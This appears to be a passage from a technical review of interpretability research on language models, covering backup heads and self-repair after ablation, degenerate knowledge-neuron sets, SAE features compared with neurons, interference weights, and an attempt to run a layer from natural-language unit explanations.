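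One experiment removed a single late attention head in each of four models and measured how the final MLP layer's neurons changed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated the most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. In Pythia-160M, the top neuron had usually been lowering the correct logit before the head was removed and lowered it less afterwards, as would be expected from erasure.

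The important neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the tokens. The repair is also less sparse than it appears from the top neurons alone. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change a little, in directions that partly cancel. The biggest of thousands of changes will look large even if many are noise, so some of these "repairing" neurons may have little to do with the missing head.

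An erasure neuron's label in a neuron map should mention what the neuron responds to. "Lowers the logit of Paris" is incomplete if the neuron does so only when an earlier part of the model has already raised that logit. The evidence on MLP neurons is indirect, because Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads and then observed the neurons. Their experiment doesn't show whether models compensate to a similar degree for the loss of single neurons.

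It isn't clear why models do this. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may act as a draft of the answer, with many layers each correcting the errors that remain. A later head would then do a task whenever an earlier one hadn't. As evidence, they point out that some backup heads do the main heads' job in ordinary text, without any ablation. Against this, models don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token.

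### Finding the backups

A direct way to find a backup is to ablate a candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components. A backup should matter much more the second time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether this identifies real backups or only reflects general damage. It searches 5,000 random sets of three attention heads and keeps the 16 that best match the real set in how much harm ablating them does, how far it shifts the predictions, and how deep the heads are in the model.

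Each set's score measures how well removing it separated known backups from other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The real set scored about 0.94, and the matched sets averaged 0.40. Matching on damage makes this a much harder control than random heads alone. Holding the normalisation fixed made the backups stand out more clearly, so rescaling can't explain them.

The baseline that replaces a neuron's activation still matters. Suppose the activation is 6 on singular sentences and 4 on plural ones. Replacing 6 with 4 gives the neuron its plural value, while replacing it with 0 changes the activation three times as much in the same direction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these replacements as different doses of one intervention and measures how the effect changes with the dose. If a backup appears only when the dose pushes the neuron far outside its normal range, it may play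 no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Ablating a neuron may change nothing even if the neuron has a role, because redundancy can hide it. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that certain MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, store facts. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* that a fact can have several separate sets of knowledge neurons, each able to express it alone. Each set also helps to store other facts, so the sets aren't simple copies. The researchers call such a collection degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job.

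To find these sets, Chen and colleagues define the distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers as 1 divided by the size of the weight between them. For neurons in layers further apart, they use the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Their algorithm gradually raises a distance limit, joins neurons within it, and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of limits. It then discards clusters that can't express the fact with high enough probability.

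In GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, suppressing some of a fact's neuron sets lowered the answer's probability by less than 20% as long as one set remained. Suppressing all of them lowered it by about 40% to 60%. Someone who suppressed a single set could therefore wrongly conclude that it had little to do with the fact.

Part of this pattern follows from the selection. The algorithm keeps only sets that can each express the fact, so the answer should survive as long as one set remains. The selection doesn't guarantee the larger drop at the end, so that drop is better evidence. But about half of the original probability remains even then, so the sets don't contain everything the model uses to recall the fact.

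Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on altered facts and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. These neurons overlapped with the degenerate sets by about 80%, compared with 61% for all knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and 3% for random neurons. This supports the idea that neurons are a meaningful unit for facts. However, neurons that are very active on factual text get larger gradients, so their weights will change more regardless of what they store. Random neurons matched for activity would be a fairer comparison.

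### Neurons or learned features for facts

In another 2025 paper, *The Knowledge Microscope*, the same research group (Chen, Cao and colleagues) argued for features by comparing knowledge neurons with SAE features in Gemma 2 models. They measured the fraction by which the correct answer's probability fell after ablation, and how well a language model could predict a neuron's or feature's activations from a description.

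| Unit | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Description score, 2B | Description score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Features were also more selective than neurons. They were strongly active on facts of the kind they matched and mostly inactive on others, while the neurons' activations did not separate the two.

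The headline comparison favours features too much because they come from the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of attention and earlier layers. Features of MLP activations allow a fairer comparison, and they still do much better than neurons. But each of these features is a direction across thousands of neurons, so ablating one can change many neurons. To ablate a feature, Chen and colleagues also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the reconstruction error may cause some of the fall in probability. The neurons' low description scores also depend partly on the labelling. Choi and colleagues' labels for Llama's neurons scored much higher, though on text that favoured strong activations.

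Li and Subramani's results look less favourable to features. On Gemma-2-2B, sets of SAE features were about as specific to their tasks as sets of neurons (a gap of 28.3% of the intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons), equally necessary, and only slightly more consistent between examples. The two findings are compatible. When a researcher can change only a few units, features have an advantage because each one can capture a pattern spread over many neurons. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of units, which is enough for neurons to cover the same patterns. Features therefore seem better for short descriptions of factual recall, while neurons remain adequate for finding which parts of a layer a task depends on.

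### What the weights conceal

A list of the tokens that a neuron promotes shows its direct connections to the vocabulary. Researchers call such a connection a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a single number, and it comes instead from combining what one part writes with what another reads. Because many features share a residual stream with few dimensions, some virtual weights will be large by accident. These are called interference weights, and they do nothing useful or make predictions worse.

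Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated this in 2026 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the rise in loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions:

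effectiveness = ½ · average over tokens of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and the variance is computed using the token probabilities p. Suppose one weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5. Their scores are about 0.0002 and 0.031, so the second weight is about 150 times as effective. A list of the most promoted tokens would show only the first weight's effect.

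Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down and "E" up to second place. Sorting by size isn't always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already pointed to sensible tokens.

The same problem affects the interpretation of a unit's input weights. One feature was active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights were on inputs that encode position in the text. Those inputs were nearly cancelled by others that arrived through attention, so their sum was roughly constant. The most important weights were negative and kept the feature off on other kinds of white space. Someone who labelled the feature from its largest weights would have mistaken it for a position detector.

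Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But tens of millions still remained, because writing out every virtual weight had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average. The researchers therefore doubt that removing interference will be enough to make the model readable, and suggest looking for better units.

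This is a tiny model without normalisation, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the percentages may not hold for other models. The "utions" example is still hard to dismiss, because it connects one token directly to another and doesn't depend on how well anyone has labelled a neuron or feature. Interference also casts some doubt on clustering methods that use weights alone, like the search for degenerate sets, because two neurons can have a large weight between them and never be active together. Checking how often they are active together would be an easy precaution.

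### Running a layer from its labels

The most demanding test of a map is to replace the layer with it. If the labels accurately describe when each unit is active, a reader with only the labels and the text should be able to predict the activations, and the model should still work when those predictions replace the real activations.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with transcoder units in place of the original neurons. They trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 units of which 32 are active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of every unit. The rest of the procedure, for each of 10,000 passages, was:

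1. Give Llama 3 8B the passage and one unit's explanation, and ask it to rate from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be on the last token.
2. Adjust the ratings so that their distribution for each unit matches that of its true activations.
3. Repeat for all units and keep the 32 highest predictions.
4. Put these into the transcoder, run the rest of the model, and measure the loss.

This took about 327 million predictions. The rewritten model did about as well as a version of Pythia that had seen only 10–15% of its training data, and setting the layer's output to zero gave a similar loss. Ignoring the explanations and predicting that every unit was inactive would have done only slightly worse. The transcoder caused part of the drop in performance, since using it with its true activations already reduced performance to that of Pythia about 25% of the way through training.

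Paulo and Belrose trace the failure mainly to explanations that are too broad. On average, Llama correctly recognised an inactive unit about 80% of the time. That rate is too low here because almost all the units are inactive on any token. It would produce more than 6,500 false alarms, when only 32 units are really active. Even at 99%, there would be about 327 false alarms, and at most 9% of the positive predictions would be right. Adjusting the ratings removed many false alarms but also some units that really were active. The results were much worse without the adjustment.

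Some of the failure may come from the method. When Paulo and Belrose based the adjustment on the actual distribution of ratings instead of an estimate from a separate sample, the rewritten model did better than zeroing the output. They think a larger sample might have helped, but it would have cost too much to try. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also make better use of the same explanations. Replacing units whose explanations had scored well in earlier tests did less damage than replacing randomly chosen ones, so the quality of the explanations matters.

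The experiment doesn't measure how well labels for the original neurons would work. The original layer has 3,072 neurons, fewer than a tenth as many, so false alarms would have fewer chances to occur. But far more than 32 of them can be active at once, and the labels would have to predict how active each one is, which takes more than a description of what it responds to.

Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes training a system to explain in words how a stack of layers turns its input into its output, without analyzing individual units. The work is unfinished.
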